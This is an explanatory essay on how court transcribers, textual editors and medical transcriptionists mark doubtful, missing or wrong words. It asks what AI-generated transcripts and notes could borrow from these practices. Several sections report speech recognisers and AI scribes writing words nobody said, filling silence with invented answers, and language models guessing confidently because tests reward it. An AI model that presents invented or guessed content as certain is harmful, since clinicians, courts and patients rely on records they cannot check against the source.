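# How professions mark uncertainty in records, and what AI output could borrow

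## What marks of uncertainty in a record tell the reader

A mark of uncertainty is any sign, word or layout that shows the reader of a record that a passage is doubtful, missing, inferred or wrong in the source. Examples include the note "[inaudible]" in a court transcript, the square brackets around restored letters in an edition of a Greek inscription, the word "probably" in a radiologist's report and the confidence level attached to an intelligence assessment. These marks are written for readers who usually have only the record and not its source. An appeal judge was not in the courtroom, and few readers of an inscription will see the stone. Software now writes many similar records, such as transcripts, summaries and draft notes. Much of this text comes from large language models (LLMs), programs that generate text by predicting it piece by piece, and by default they write plain prose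 without these marks.

### An unmarked transcript

Take an invented voicemail to a clinic. A woman is calling about her father, who, she says, takes hydroxyzine for his blood pressure. Hydroxyzine is an antihistamine. The blood pressure drug is hydralazine, so she has almost certainly mixed up two similar names. She gives the dose, and on the recording it could be "fifteen" or "fifty" milligrams. A truck passes while she explains how often he takes it, and one word disappears under the noise. A speech recogniser, the kind of program that turns audio into text, might produce this:

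> Hi, this is Ana Reyes, I'm calling about my father. He's on hydroxyzine for his blood pressure, 50 milligrams, twice a day. He hasn't missed any doses, but since Sunday he's been dizzy when he stands up. Could somebody call me back?

A nurse who reads this cannot know that "50" was one of two candidates, or that nothing audible supports "twice". The nurse may notice that hydroxyzine does not treat blood pressure, but cannot tell whether the caller misspoke or the software got the name wrong. If the software had silently changed the name to hydralazine, the nurse would not see even that mismatch.

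Such mix-ups happen between people too. ISMP Canada (2006), a medication-safety organisation, reprinted the case of a doctor who phoned in an order for 15 mg of hydralazine. The nurse heard 50 and injected two and a half 20 mg vials. The patient's heart raced and blood pressure dropped, and a rapid infusion of fluids was needed to restore the blood pressure. The Pennsylvania Patient Safety Advisory describes a nurse who mistook a spoken order for clonidine as one for Klonopin. NCC MERP's *Recommendations to Reduce Medication Errors Associated with Verbal Medication Orders and Prescriptions* recommends, as one remedy, that the speaker also say the digits, "five zero milligrams". This helps only if the speaker remembers to do it, and the daughter on the voicemail didn't add the digits.

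Speech recognisers also write words that nobody said. For *HALAS* (2026), Barański, Jasiński and colleagues ran seven recognisers on recordings of company earnings calls and asked annotators to mark any passage with no phonetic match in the audio. All seven systems produced such passages, in 21 to 44 percent of the clips. The team had picked clips on which the systems disagreed, so everyday rates are much lower. *Reducing Hallucinated Transcripts in Whisper via Hallucination Space Projection* (2026) reports that Koenecke and colleagues found unsupported content in about 1 percent of transcriptions by Whisper, OpenAI's speech recogniser, and that about 38 percent of those cases contained potentially harmful or misleading statements. One version of Whisper also returned text for 40.3 percent of recordings that contained no speech. Fluency is little help in finding the invented words. In the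 HALAS data, a standard measure of how unexpected a text is to a language model did little better than chance at identifying them.

By the time the nurse replays the voicemail to check it, they have already read "50". Fraser (2018), in *'Assisting' listeners to hear words that aren't there*, tested how a suggested reading affects what listeners hear. First, 76 people transcribed an unclear one-minute recording from a murder trial without any hints. One wrote "Adelaide bank account", a phrase Fraser had made up because it loosely fitted some of the syllables, and 19 more wrote only "bank account". Fraser then gave the full phrase to 37 of the listeners and asked them to find it. All 37 did, and 25 said they definitely heard it. A second phrase, which fitted the sound badly, persuaded far fewer. "Fifty" fits the voicemail very well, so replaying it after reading "50" is a weak test, and an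 uncertainty mark helps most if it is there at the first reading.

### Five kinds of doubt

The voicemail gives a careful transcriber five different things to report.

| What the mark reports | Where it arises in the voicemail | What the writer of the mark asserts |
|---|---|---|
| Doubtful reading | "50", which may be "15" | This is my best reading of sounds I partly made out |
| Omission | The word under the truck noise | There was a word here, and the record lacks it |
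| Supplied text | "Twice", if the transcriber takes it from the patient's chart | I inferred this word; I did not hear it |
| Error in the source | "Hydroxyzine" | The caller did say this, and the slip is hers |
| Doubt about a claim | "He hasn't missed any doses" | She said this clearly, but it may not be true |

The Text Encoding Initiative (TEI), a consortium that maintains a standard for encoding texts in digital form, has separate tags for most of these. Its tag for a gap takes a reason, such as "illegible", "inaudible" or "editorial", so a reader can distinguish a word lost to noise from one an editor chose to leave out. TEI's *Representation of Primary Sources* gives the example of *daga*, a word whose last three letters have been worn by rubbing in the manuscript of the Elder Edda, a collection of Old Norse poems. A transcriber who can still read the letters clearly tags only the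 damage. One who is less confident of the reading tags them as unclear. One who cannot read them, but accepts a conjecture by the scholar Finnur Jónsson, tags them as supplied and names him. All three transcriptions contain the same letters, so a reader needs the tags to know whether the transcriber read them in the manuscript or relied on a conjecture.

TEI separates supplied text, which fills a gap, from corrections because only a correction implies a mistake in the original. When correcting a text, an editor can keep the faulty form and put the right one beside it, as with a Latin inscription that has *dedikararunt* where the carver needed *dedikarunt*. In the voicemail, that would mean leaving "hydroxyzine" in place and adding "hydralazine" as the likely intended name.

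Marks for a doubtful reading, an omission, supplied text and a source error all concern how accurately the record reproduces its source. A clearer recording would settle whether she said "fifteen", what the truck drowned out and whether she said "hydroxyzine". (Recognizing "hydroxyzine" as a slip takes some knowledge of pharmacology, but the mark shows that the word was copied correctly.) Doubt about a claim concerns whether the claim is true. Even a perfect recording would not show whether her father skipped a pill on Tuesday, which someone would have to check by counting the pills.

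People who test LLMs for false statements encounter the same division. In *The Labeling Problem in Hallucination Detection Benchmarks*, Valjakka, Mylläri and colleagues (2026) separate two standards for judging a model's answer against a reference answer. An answer fails on faithfulness if it contains any claim that the reference does not support. It fails on factual correctness only if a claim contradicts the reference, or is specific and untrue. A right answer with a true extra detail therefore fails the first standard and passes the second. The team labelled 900 answers by hand for factual correctness and found that automatic graders applying the faithfulness standard erred mainly by failing answers that were factually correct. Rewording the instructions to ask about factual correctness brought most of the LLM graders closer to the human labels. In the voicemail transcript, too, a statement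 can be unsupported but true, or supported but false. Nothing in the audio supports "twice a day", though that might still be what the father does. The daughter did say "he hasn't missed any doses", word for word, but she might be wrong.

### Forms of mark

A record can mark the same doubt in several ways. The most compact is an inline sign, such as a bracket, a dot under a letter, or a question mark after the "50". It shows exactly which word is in doubt but has room for little else. A phrase such as "probably 50" reads more naturally and gives a rough degree of doubt, though two readers may attach quite different odds to "probably". A graded scale specifies the degree. TEI allows an editor to rate confidence in a correction. Its example encodes confidence in a scholar's change of "wight" to "wright" in Chaucer's *Wife of Bath's Prologue*, once as "medium" and once as 0.7.

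A note in the margin or at the foot of the page can give the reason for a doubt ("truck noise; could be fifteen") and the name of whoever made the judgement. In TEI, editors can also use a prose note to record a doubt when they cannot say precisely which part of the encoding it affects.

A certificate covers a whole document, as when a court reporter signs a statement that a transcript is accurate. It makes a named person responsible for the record, but it does not show which words are uncertain. The line "automated transcript, may contain errors" at the top of the voicemail would be weaker because nobody signs it, and the nurse would still not know whether the dose was transcribed correctly.

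### Calibration, reliance and hallucination

A degree of confidence is worth printing only if it matches how often the statements prove right, which is called calibration. Suppose a transcription program gives 50 doses a confidence of 90 percent and another 50 a confidence of 50 percent. If it is well calibrated, about 45 doses in the first group and 25 in the second are right, or 70 in all. If 35 are right in each group instead, the total still matches the average confidence of 70 percent, but a "90 percent" dose is no more likely to be right than a "50 percent" one. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this distinction with a weather forecaster, an example from A. P. Dawid (1982). The loose standard requires only that the forecaster's average prediction equal the average frequency of rain. Dawid's stricter standard requires rain on about 30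 percent of the days with a 30 percent forecast, and likewise for every other number.

Uncertainty marks can be calibrated without being useful. If a program labels all 100 doses "70 percent" and 70 of them are right, the labels are perfectly calibrated, but they don't show the nurse which 30 to check.

*Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI* (Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues, 2025) treats reliance as a behaviour, distinct from trust, which is a state of mind. A nurse who distrusts the transcript but has no time to replay the message, and so copies "50 mg" into the chart, has relied on it. If the daughter said "fifteen", the nurse has overrelied, which means acting on a system's output when it is wrong. The paper also counts the opposite failure, when people ignore output that is sound. Marking every second word could easily cause this, because a nurse who has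 to ring back about every message gains nothing from the transcript. A good mark therefore lowers reliance on the doubtful words without lowering it elsewhere, and an experiment that measures only whether readers became more cautious doesn't test whether they still rely on the rest.

Hallucination usually means fluent output that the source or the facts do not support. *A comprehensive taxonomy of hallucinations in Large Language Models* (2025) divides it using the distinction already drawn between record and world. If an article reports that the US regulator approved an Ebola vaccine in 2019 and a summary says the regulator rejected it, the summary is unfaithful to its source. A statement that contradicts real-world knowledge is a failure of factuality. Narrower definitions can classify the same word differently. *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*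 (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026) uses the term for a confident, plausible falsehood, whereas the HALAS annotators looked for words with no counterpart in the sound. Suppose the caller did say "twice" under the truck noise. The program's "twice" would be a hallucination under the HALAS rule, since there was nothing audible to match, but a lucky correct guess under the other definition. If she said "fifteen", the program's "50" is a plausible falsehood, but the HALAS annotators would class it as an ordinary phonetic error. These differences make hallucination rates from different studies hard to compare.

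### Why the prose looks the same throughout

An LLM writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, computing a probability for every possible next token and then selecting one. Training on huge amounts of text makes it very good at whatever recurs. Grammar, spelling and tone recur constantly, while a stranger's birthday may appear once or never. The sentence around a fact is therefore equally well formed whether the fact was common in the training text, follows from the context or has no basis at all. Kalai and colleagues proved that, in a simplified setting, the share of facts a model gets wrong after this stage of training should be at least about the share that appear exactly once in its training text. If a fifth of birthdays appear once, the model should get at least about a fifth of birthdays wrong. Later training could teach a model to mark its guesses, but most popular tests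 reward guessing. They give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know", so a guess with a 30 percent chance of being right scores 0.3 points on average, while "I don't know" scores zero. Readers don't see the token probabilities unless somebody chooses to display them, and how well those probabilities track the truth is a separate question.

*Probing and Mitigating Hallucinations in Speech-augmented Language Models for Automatic Speech Recognition* (2026), which studies speech recognisers built around language models, cites earlier findings that invented words often appear when a model relies too much on language patterns and its own previous words, and too little on its input. The relevant information may even be present inside the model. In the experiments of *Beyond Transcription* (2025), Whisper's internal activations cleanly separated speech from other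 sounds, yet it wrote confident transcripts of both.

The wording of an AI model's answer is a weak guide to whether the answer is right. *Wrong with Confidence* (Sadi, Tasin and colleagues, 2026) put 142 factual questions to five open-weight models, which anyone can download, once in full and once with the key reference cut out, so that a question about Geronimo became "Of which tribe was this chief?" The models asked for clarification or declined to answer in about a third of the cut-down cases. When they did answer, they were wrong 52 percent of the time, against 39 percent for the full questions. Only 27 of the 471 answers to cut-down questions mentioned the missing context or the assumption the model had made. Across both versions, three quarters of the wrong answers had no hedge such as "I think" or "might". Hedged answers were wrong more often than unhedged ones, 64 percent of the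 time against 40, so a hedge gave some warning, but a reader who trusted every unhedged answer would still often have been misled. The scoring counted "likely" and "generally" as unhedged, so it somewhat understated how often the models hedged, and the test included none of the leading closed models.

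## Court transcripts: inaudible, phonetic and sic

Court transcribers work under written rules for showing which words they could not make out, which names they spelled by ear and which mistakes belong to the speaker. Alaska's rules are in the Alaska Court System's *Manual of Transcript Procedures* (2016). The court system revised the manual in February 2023, and the State of Alaska's *Alaska Administrative Code* also applies it to transcripts of some board hearings. Federal courts use a uniform format, in force since 1944, which appears in the Judicial Conference's *Guide to Judiciary Policy*. (The Judicial Conference makes policy for the federal courts.)

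### From speech to page

Some reporters take down speech on a stenotype, a small keyboard that writes a syllable or a word when they press several keys at once. Software then turns the keystrokes into English. Others repeat what they hear into a stenomask, a covered microphone that keeps people in the room from hearing them. Many courts instead make an audio recording, which a transcriber types up later. The title page of a federal transcript must name both the method of recording and the method of transcription, so a reader can usually tell whether the transcriber was in the room. A reporter in the room can see a witness nod or ask to hear an answer again, but someone typing from a recording can only replay the audio.

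The Alaska and federal rules both require every word, including grammatical mistakes, misstatements and remarks that the judge ordered struck, but they let the transcriber drop "um" and stutters unless the omission would change the meaning. Alaska transcribers edit lawyers and judges more heavily than witnesses. A lawyer's "Did -- did you -- did you know" becomes "Did you know", while a witness's repeated words stay in. Under the federal rules, transcribers normally leave out anyone's false starts, so a witness's hesitation that would appear in an Alaska transcript may be missing from a federal one.

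### The marks and what they assert

Alaskan transcribers must make every effort to work out a garbled word, "but do not guess". If they fail, they type "(indiscernible)" and may add a reason, as in "(indiscernible - cough)", "(indiscernible - simultaneous speech)" or "(indiscernible - recording malfunction)". The reason gives the reader some idea of how much was lost, since a cough probably hides a word or two and a malfunction could hide much more. The mark itself doesn't show how much is missing. In one example from their manual, a lawyer at the bench says "I need to (indiscernible) until then", where the missing part could be one word or many.

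In the clinic voicemail, a transcriber could mark the word drowned out by the truck as "(indiscernible - truck noise)". The dose is harder to mark because neither set of rules has a notation for words the transcriber partly made out. A transcriber who thinks the caller said "fifty" but isn't sure must either print "50" as though it were certain or replace it with "(indiscernible)". The second choice shows the doubt but omits the useful fact that the dose was one of two numbers.

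If a lawyer clearly asks a question and the recording has no sound in reply, Alaskan transcribers type "(No audible response)". If there is an indistinct sound that might be a reply, they type "(Indiscernible)". Neither mark shows whether the witness nodded. The federal rules make the lawyers, and sometimes the judge, responsible for describing significant gestures aloud. Once they have done so, the reporter may add "(Nods head up and down)".

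Transcribers use "(ph)", for phonetic, to mark a word whose spelling is uncertain. An Alaskan transcriber who cannot find the correct spelling of a name or word after a diligent search of the internet and court records writes it as it sounds and puts "(ph)" after it. The mark means that the transcriber is confident of the sound but guessed the spelling. It must follow the word every time the word appears, which helps a reader who opens a long transcript in the middle.

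A transcriber writes "[sic]" after a word to assert both that the speaker said it and that it is wrong. The manual's examples include "rheumatic [sic] arthritis", where the usual term is "rheumatoid", a witness called Christine whom people keep calling "Christina [sic]", and a misstated case number. Translators of news reports use "[as received]" for a similar purpose. The transcriber can confirm from the recording what the speaker said, but needs outside knowledge to recognize that it is wrong. A transcriber who knows little medicine will type "rheumatic arthritis" with no mark, so readers can't assume that somebody has checked an unmarked term. In the voicemail transcript, "hydroxyzine [sic]" would have kept the nurse from blaming the software, but it would not have identified the right drug.

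Two dashes show that speech broke off. They can mark a change of thought, an unfinished word ("Abou -- approximately what time") or an interruption, in which case they appear again where the first speaker resumes. Unlike "(indiscernible)", dashes normally imply that nothing is missing, because the speaker stopped there. The difference is less clear when a voice fades, because the manual prescribes dashes when a speaker "fades out before ending a sentence" but also offers "(indiscernible - voice lowered)". A reader who sees only the dashes cannot tell whether the last few words were too quiet to hear or were never said.

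Alaskan transcribers may also add facts missing from the recording if they name the source. For example, a court may admit an exhibit without anyone saying so aloud, but the clerk writes it down. The transcript then reads "(Plaintiff's exhibit 2 admitted - see clerk's log notes)". This resembles TEI's tag for supplied text, which can name the scholar behind a conjecture. Transcribers may use quotation marks only when they can check the quotation against the original. Otherwise, they type the speaker's "quote" and "unquote" as words.

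| What happens in court | Alaska Court System | Judicial Conference |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody can make out the words | "(indiscernible)", with an optional reason | "Inaudible" or "indiscernible", only if transcription is impossible |
| A witness gives no spoken answer | "(No audible response)" | A note of the gesture, if counsel or the court refers to it |
| The spelling is a guess | "(ph)" after every use | No mark prescribed |
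| The speaker uses a wrong word | The word as spoken, with "[sic]" | The word as spoken, no mark prescribed |
| Someone interrupts | Two dashes at the break and where speech resumes | A dash at the break and where speech resumes |

### Pressure against leaving gaps

The federal rules allow the label "inaudible" but describe any use of it as highly undesirable and incomplete records as "unacceptable in a court of law". Gaps in the record can lead to a new trial. ABA Journal's *Court reporters are fighting back against generative AI* (2024) describes a 2020 conviction for aggravated disorderly conduct in Cleveland. The trial court did not switch on its audio system until after the prosecution had begun cross-examining, and the appeal court ordered a new trial because it could not properly review the old one. A North Carolina appeal court also ordered a new trial after a recording failure left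 out crucial parts of a victim's testimony.

A transcriber under this kind of pressure has an incentive to guess, much like a language model that gets no reward in training for answering "I don't know", because a plausible wrong word is harder to notice than a gap. Alaska's quality standard guards against some of this. It requires transcripts by the court system's own staff and contractors to be at least 99.95 percent accurate, measured by the major errors in a random sample. Omitting an "uh-huh" that the speaker meant as a yes is a major error, while omitting an introductory "Okay" is minor. Contractors must also submit an audio evaluation form whenever the recording hindered their work, which lets them explain gaps that were not their fault. But checking a sample catches a wrong guess only if the checker listens to the recording and hears something different.

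### The certificate and the errata sheet

The last page of a transcript carries a signed certificate. In the federal version for stenographers, the reporter certifies "a correct transcript from the record of proceedings". Someone who types up another reporter's notes certifies a correct transcript of those notes "to the best of my ability", and declares no family tie to the action or financial interest in it. For recorded hearings, the transcriber certifies only that the transcript matches the official sound recording. If the microphone failed to pick up the word "not", the transcriber can truthfully certify a sentence that means the opposite of what the speaker meant.

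In Alaska, everyone who transcribed any part of the record must sign the certificate. An Alaskan appeals court opinion published by FindLaw quotes a rule that a transcript may be certified "only by the person who prepared" it, so a supervisor or lawyer can't certify someone else's work.

An errata sheet lets a witness correct the transcript of a deposition, which is testimony given under oath before a trial and outside the courtroom. Under Rule 30(e) of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, the witness gets 30 days to review the transcript and list changes "in form or substance", with reasons, if the witness or a party asks before the deposition ends. The officer who took the deposition attaches the list to the transcript. Federal appeal courts have disagreed about how far the changes may go. In *Thorn v. Sundstrand* (2000), the Seventh Circuit ruled out a change that contradicts the transcript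 unless it could plausibly be correcting a transcription error, such as a dropped "not". In *Podell v. Citicorp* (1997), the Second Circuit held that the original answer stays in the record alongside the new one. A witness can use the sheet to correct an error that the reporter never suspected and so could not have marked, but may also use it to improve an answer they regret.

Lawyers often use a deposition transcript at trial to challenge a witness's testimony. Rachel Jeantel faced this in 2013 at the trial of George Zimmerman, who had killed her teenage friend Trayvon Martin. She denied saying something that the transcript attributed to her. The linguist Taylor Jones later listened to the deposition tape and concluded that the transcript was wrong, as did the linguists John Rickford and Sharese King.

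### Errors that reporters do not notice

Jeantel speaks African American English, a dialect with its own consistent grammatical rules. Her case prompted *Testifying While Black* (Jones, Kalbfeld and colleagues, 2019), which tested how well Philadelphia court reporters transcribe the dialect. Jones and Kalbfeld describe the method in a blog post of the same name. Nine native speakers recorded 83 sentences taken from real speech, covering 13 features of the dialect, such as the "be" in "he be workin'", which means that he usually works. The 27 reporters, a third of the city's official pool, heard each sentence twice at high volume, followed by ten seconds of silence. They wrote down what they heard and paraphrased it in "classroom English". All of them said the sound was better than they were used to in court.

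Certifying bodies require 95 or 98 percent accuracy, but they test mainly on the speech of lawyers and judges. None of the 27 court reporters reached 95 percent. On average they got 82.9 percent of the words and 59.5 percent of the sentences right. Jones and Kalbfeld report that the errors changed the who, what, when or where in 31 percent of the sentences. The reporters' race, gender, education and experience made no significant difference. The reporters did even worse at paraphrasing, though Jones and Kalbfeld give inconsistent figures, with 33 percent of paraphrases correct in one place and 77 percent wrong in another.

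Some of the mistakes would matter a great deal in testimony. One reporter heard "he don't be in that neighborhood", meaning that he is not usually there, and wrote "We going to be in this neighborhood". "He a delivery man" became "he's Larry, man". The reporter paraphrased the first sentence as "We are going to be in this neighborhood", apparently unaware of any mistake. Court rules on marks could not have helped much there, because transcribers can only mark doubts they have.

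In other cases there were signs of trouble. A reporter who turned "Mark sister friend been got married" into "Wallets is the friend big" offered no paraphrase, and probably knew the sentence made no sense. Another transcription contained strings of stenotype keys where words should have been. A reader can tell from the keystrokes that something failed, but could mistake "Wallets is the friend big" for the words of a confused witness. Jones and Kalbfeld do not report how often the reporters flagged a sentence as doubtful, so we can't tell from the study whether marks, used freely, would have covered most of the errors or only a few.

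The test was harder than transcribing a trial in one respect, because the sentences came without context. A court reporter hears the surrounding testimony and can ask a witness to repeat an answer. But Jones and Kalbfeld write that courts strongly discourage these requests in practice, even though they officially encourage them.

The dialect also creates a problem for "[sic]". The Alaska manual uses it to mark a grammatical slip in "Harry and Tom is [sic] two of my best friends". A transcriber who mistook "he workin'" for broken standard English could follow this example and add "[sic]" to a sentence that is correct in the speaker's dialect. The transcribed words would be accurate, but "[sic]" would wrongly indicate to an appeal judge that the witness had made a mistake.

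### Checking a transcript against the sound

Replaying the recording may not catch such errors, because a listener who has already read the transcript is no longer a neutral judge. In the same experiment that persuaded people to hear the invented "Adelaide bank account", Fraser also tested "At the start we made a pact", a phrase from the police transcript in the murder trial. The phrase played a crucial part in the conviction, but earlier research had shown it to be inaccurate. None of the 76 listeners wrote anything like it before Fraser suggested it. Of the 39 who then listened for it, 11 thought they heard it, or were sure they did, where it supposedly occurred.

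Fraser also invited the listeners to transcribe the recording again. Of the 30 who did so after being given "Adelaide bank account", 24 wrote the full phrase. In a different part of the recording, the share who wrote "bank" rose from 3 to 37 percent. A wrong phrase can thus change how people hear other parts of a conversation.

*Injustice Arising from the Unnoticed Power of Priming* (Fraser and Kinoshita, 2021) used a 1994 emergency call from New Zealand in which David Bain reported finding his family murdered. Before Bain's 2009 retrial for the murders, a police officer thought he heard "I shot the prick" in four seconds of heavy breathing on the recording. Phonetics experts on both sides rejected this reading. The courts kept the four seconds out of the evidence, and the jury acquitted Bain.

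Fifty students first listened to the passage with no suggestion of what it said. None heard the officer's phrase, "I shot the prick", about a third heard "I can't breathe", and 19 heard no words at all. The researchers then suggested the two phrases one after the other, in a different order for each half of the group. About half the students accepted "I shot the prick" in either order, including some who had confidently heard something else moments before. By the end, only six still heard no words. Offering an alternative did not reliably undo the effect of the officer's version: 84 percent accepted "I can't breathe" when it came first, but only 68 percent when it came second. *Interpretation of a Crisis Call* (Fraser, Stevenson and Marks, 2011), an earlier study, also gave its 190 participants evidence about the case. Many kept hearing the officer's phrase even after learning that the transcript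 was wrong, and it influenced their verdicts.

These results support the Alaskan rule against guessing. They also count against a simple remedy for the lack of a mark for doubtful readings, which is to print the best guess with a question mark, as in "[fifty?]". Fraser and Kinoshita presented their phrases tentatively, with the words "Some people think they hear", and still changed what half the students heard, so a question mark might do no better. "(Indiscernible)" suggests no wording, so anyone who replays the tape can listen without a guess in mind. If the reader has no access to the recording, a hedged guess is better than nothing, provided the reader takes the hedge seriously.

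The Philadelphia study tested what reporters write, and Fraser's experiments tested what listeners hear. Neither tested whether judges and jurors take such marks seriously, how a juror fills in "(inaudible)", or whether "[sic]" makes a witness seem less credible.

### Machine transcripts and silence

A human transcriber who hears nothing can type "(No audible response)", but speech recognisers often write words instead. *Reducing Hallucinated Transcripts in Whisper via Hallucination Space Projection* recounts that a 2024 study of Whisper by Koenecke and colleagues found more invented content in recordings with long pauses. Such pauses are common in people with aphasia, a language disorder that often follows a stroke, so the failure harms some speakers more than others, as *How to Reduce Whisper Hallucination* (2026) points out.

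Whisper's training may explain this. Its developers did not check the training data by hand, and silence, noise or music could be paired with unrelated text. According to *Whisper Hallucination Detection and Mitigation via Hidden Representation Steering and Sparse AutoEncoders* (2026), the model learned to associate such sounds with fluent sentences. Whisper has a built-in filter meant to detect when nobody is speaking, but some clips without speech get past it.

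More recent systems have the same weakness. *Whisper-Aware LLM* (2026) tested several on files that contained only noise, for which the correct transcript is blank. Qwen3-ASR and Seed-ASR wrote text for 25.2 percent of the files, Funasr-ASR for 29.3 percent and a version of Qwen2-Audio for 35.5 percent. The paper's own system, which learns to estimate how uncertain the signal is, did so for 4.5 percent, which suggests that software can learn when to leave a blank. Because the files contained only noise, these rates do not show how often the same systems would invent words in a hearing, where people are talking most of the time.

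Even a low hallucination rate could matter in court because of the kind of text Whisper invents. When it transcribes recordings without speech, it often produces repeated acknowledgments, subtitle phrases and notes of applause. If a lawyer asks, "Did he have the gun?" and the witness shakes their head, the software might write "Okay" or "Yeah" over the silence. The record would then contain an answer the witness never gave. *How to Reduce Whisper Hallucination* argues that a plausible sentence over silence is worse than an error message, because no later step that processes the text can detect it.

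Courts are nevertheless moving towards machine transcripts. In 2024, ABA Journal reported that many courts had human reporters monitoring digital recordings, while others relied solely on automation to clear up recording problems. Three proposals have followed, though none is in force. North Dakota's court administrator has proposed recording every proceeding from January 2026 and allowing speech recognition to produce the transcripts, Government Technology reports. The Minnesota Legislature's *MN Human Oversight bill draft*, from January 2026, defines human oversight of such a record as active review, verification and certification by a qualified person. The U.S. Senate's *Research and Oversight of Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Courts Act of 2026*, a bill from March, would create a task force to assess speech-to-text in the courts and recommend reforms that protect a litigant's right to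 an accurate record.

Minnesota's definition would have a person sign a text that software wrote. Alaska lets only the preparer certify a transcript, so it is not obvious who would sign there. The reviewer would read a fluent version before or while hearing the recording, much like Fraser's listeners, and a police officer checking an AI-drafted report would be in a similar position. Listening to the unclear passages first, without the text, would reduce the text's influence on what the reviewer hears. The software would have to show which passages are unclear without showing its guesses.

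## Blanks left for the author in dictated medical notes and AI-drafted police reports

When medical transcriptionists cannot make out a word in a doctor's dictation, they leave a blank instead of guessing and send the note back with a query. The doctor who spoke the missing word also signs the note, so the blank should be filled before the note is final. A court transcriber's "(indiscernible)" normally stays in the transcript for good, because by then nobody can ask the witness.

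### The transcriptionist's rule

American medical transcriptionists take their rules from the Association for Healthcare Documentation Integrity (AHDI). In the association's style guide, *Book of Style & Standards for Clinical Documentation*, Bryan (2020) tells them to type a row of underscores, or a symbol such as "###", in place of words they cannot transcribe. If a drug's name is inaudible, the note reads "The patient was sent home on ___________". The transcriptionist also flags the report, which routes it to the doctor or to quality-control staff, and may attach a comment. In one of Bryan's examples, a note gives the amputated leg as the left in one place and the right in another, and the transcriptionist adds a comment asking the doctor to resolve the discrepancy.

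AHDI's *Verbatim Transcription* (2006), a position statement, forbids transcriptionists to "close up" the space where an unintelligible word belongs. Closing up the space for a drug name could leave a sentence such as "The patient was sent home and will follow up", which gives no sign that a drug is missing.

Medical transcriptionists have more freedom than court transcribers to change what they hear. AHDI opposes word-for-word transcription and expects them to correct obvious slips without marking the change. In Bryan's example, a doctor dictates "Lipitor twenty two pills a day" and the transcriptionist types "Lipitor 20 mg 2 pills a day", adding a unit the doctor never spoke. If transcriptionists are unsure and the change could affect the medical meaning, they must leave a blank and flag it with a comment. AHDI also rules out "[sic]". A court transcriber who heard a doctor dictate "hydroxyzine"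 for high blood pressure could type "hydroxyzine [sic]", because the transcript is evidence of what somebody said. A medical transcriptionist should leave a blank and ask, because the next nurse will use the note to decide which drug to give. A blank can mean "I could not hear this" or "I heard this and think it is wrong", so the doctor needs the comment to know which.

Each flag delays the note and the bill until the doctor responds, which is why AHDI objects to hospitals that make transcriptionists flag even trivial slips. Brenda Hurley, a past president of AHDI, complained in Radiology Today that transcriptionists are "limited to the number of blanks we are allowed to leave". A cap like this encourages guessing, as does the federal courts' dislike of "inaudible".

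### Blanks that survive the signature

Zhou, Blackley and colleagues (2018), in *Analysis of Errors in Dictated Clinical Documents Assisted by Speech Recognition Software*, studied 217 notes dictated by 144 doctors at two American health care organisations in 2016. A speech recogniser wrote the first version of each note, a transcriptionist corrected it against the recording, and the doctor reviewed and signed it. The researchers compared each version with their own careful transcript of the recording and counted the differences. They called an error clinically significant if it could plausibly change how someone understood the note and so affect the patient's care, directly or through something like a billing mistake.

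| Version of the note | Errors per 100 words | Clinically significant errors | Notes with at least one such error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speech recogniser | 7.4 | 468 | 138 of 217 |
| After the transcriptionist | 0.4 | 41 | 32 of 217 |
| After the doctor signed | 0.3 | 21 | 17 of 217 |

The transcriptionists corrected most of the errors, but nobody caught "grown mass", which should have been "groin mass". In another note, the doctor prescribed oxycodone every four hours as needed for pain, but "as needed" was missing from all three versions. Nothing in the signed text would make a reader suspect either mistake.

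A blank is much easier to see, yet 16 of the 217 signed notes still contained one, usually in a form like "??__??". In three of them, the missing word was clinically significant. The most likely explanation is that the doctors barely read these notes before signing them. Zhou and colleagues point to pressure on doctors' time and question whether doctors can review their notes even superficially. They do not report how many notes had blanks when they reached the doctors, so the share that doctors filled is unknown.

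Delay makes a blank harder to fill correctly. Half the notes went unsigned for about a day or longer, and one for 146 days. A doctor who has seen dozens of patients since may no longer remember the missing word. Bryan recommends linking each blank to its time in the recording so that the doctor can replay that moment. Colleagues could open the unsigned notes in the meantime, and the blanks showed them that something was missing, as "(indiscernible)" does in a court transcript. The researchers checked later records for these patients and found no sign that the omissions had persisted.

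Speech recognisers have improved greatly since 2016, so the 7.4 percent error rate is out of date. Whether blanks were filled depended on how doctors read the notes, which better software does not necessarily change. Many hospitals have also moved to systems in which the doctor dictates straight into the record and corrects the text alone, so nobody has the job of leaving blanks.

### AI scribes

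An AI scribe also writes the note. It records the conversation between doctor and patient, and a language model turns the transcript into a draft for the doctor to edit and approve. Because the draft is a summary, the scribe can omit half of what the patient said without leaving a sentence incomplete.

*Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI* (Taylor, Jost and colleagues, 2026) describes a two-month trial of one AI scribe at the University of California, Davis, in 2024. Doctors assessed 356 draft notes from their own visits. They judged that 18 percent left out something they would have included, 11.5 percent contained information that nobody had discussed, and 9.3 percent misattributed or wrongly included real conversation. Nineteen drafts had an error that the doctor thought could cause serious harm if left uncorrected. One told a patient to start aspirin for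 ankle pain, which was not the plan. The doctors checked the drafts from memory rather than against a recording, so they would have missed the omission of anything they had also forgotten.

Asgari and colleagues counted by the sentence instead. *AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare* gives their results for 12,999 sentences that clinicians checked, with a hallucination rate of 1.47 percent and an omission rate of 3.45 percent. They judged 44 percent of the hallucinations serious enough to affect diagnosis or treatment. Their hallucination rate is compatible with the much higher one at Davis. If hallucinations fell at random, a rate of 1.47 percent per sentence would put at least one in about 14 percent of ten-sentence notes.

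Other evaluations found the same two faults. *Evaluating the Usability, Technical Performance, and Accuracy of Artificial Intelligence Scribes* compared six products for primary care and found that every one omitted something. In *Performance, acceptability, and impact of ambient listening scribe technology*, 47 percent of the outpatient staff who answered a survey had seen hallucinations, including invented drug allergies and blood pressures. That figure counts people who had ever noticed a hallucination, so it is not an error rate.

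Giving a scribe more input does not remove the problem. *Vision-Enabled AI scribes reduce omissions in clinical conversations* tested a scribe that used video as well as sound to record simulated medication histories. The scribe got 46 of 2,160 items wrong. Only 10 of these were omissions, and in the other 36 it wrote something incorrect. In one case it recorded a patient with a prawn allergy as having no known allergies. A blank allergy field would have prompted someone to ask about allergies, but a reader who sees "nil known" is likely to assume that someone already asked.

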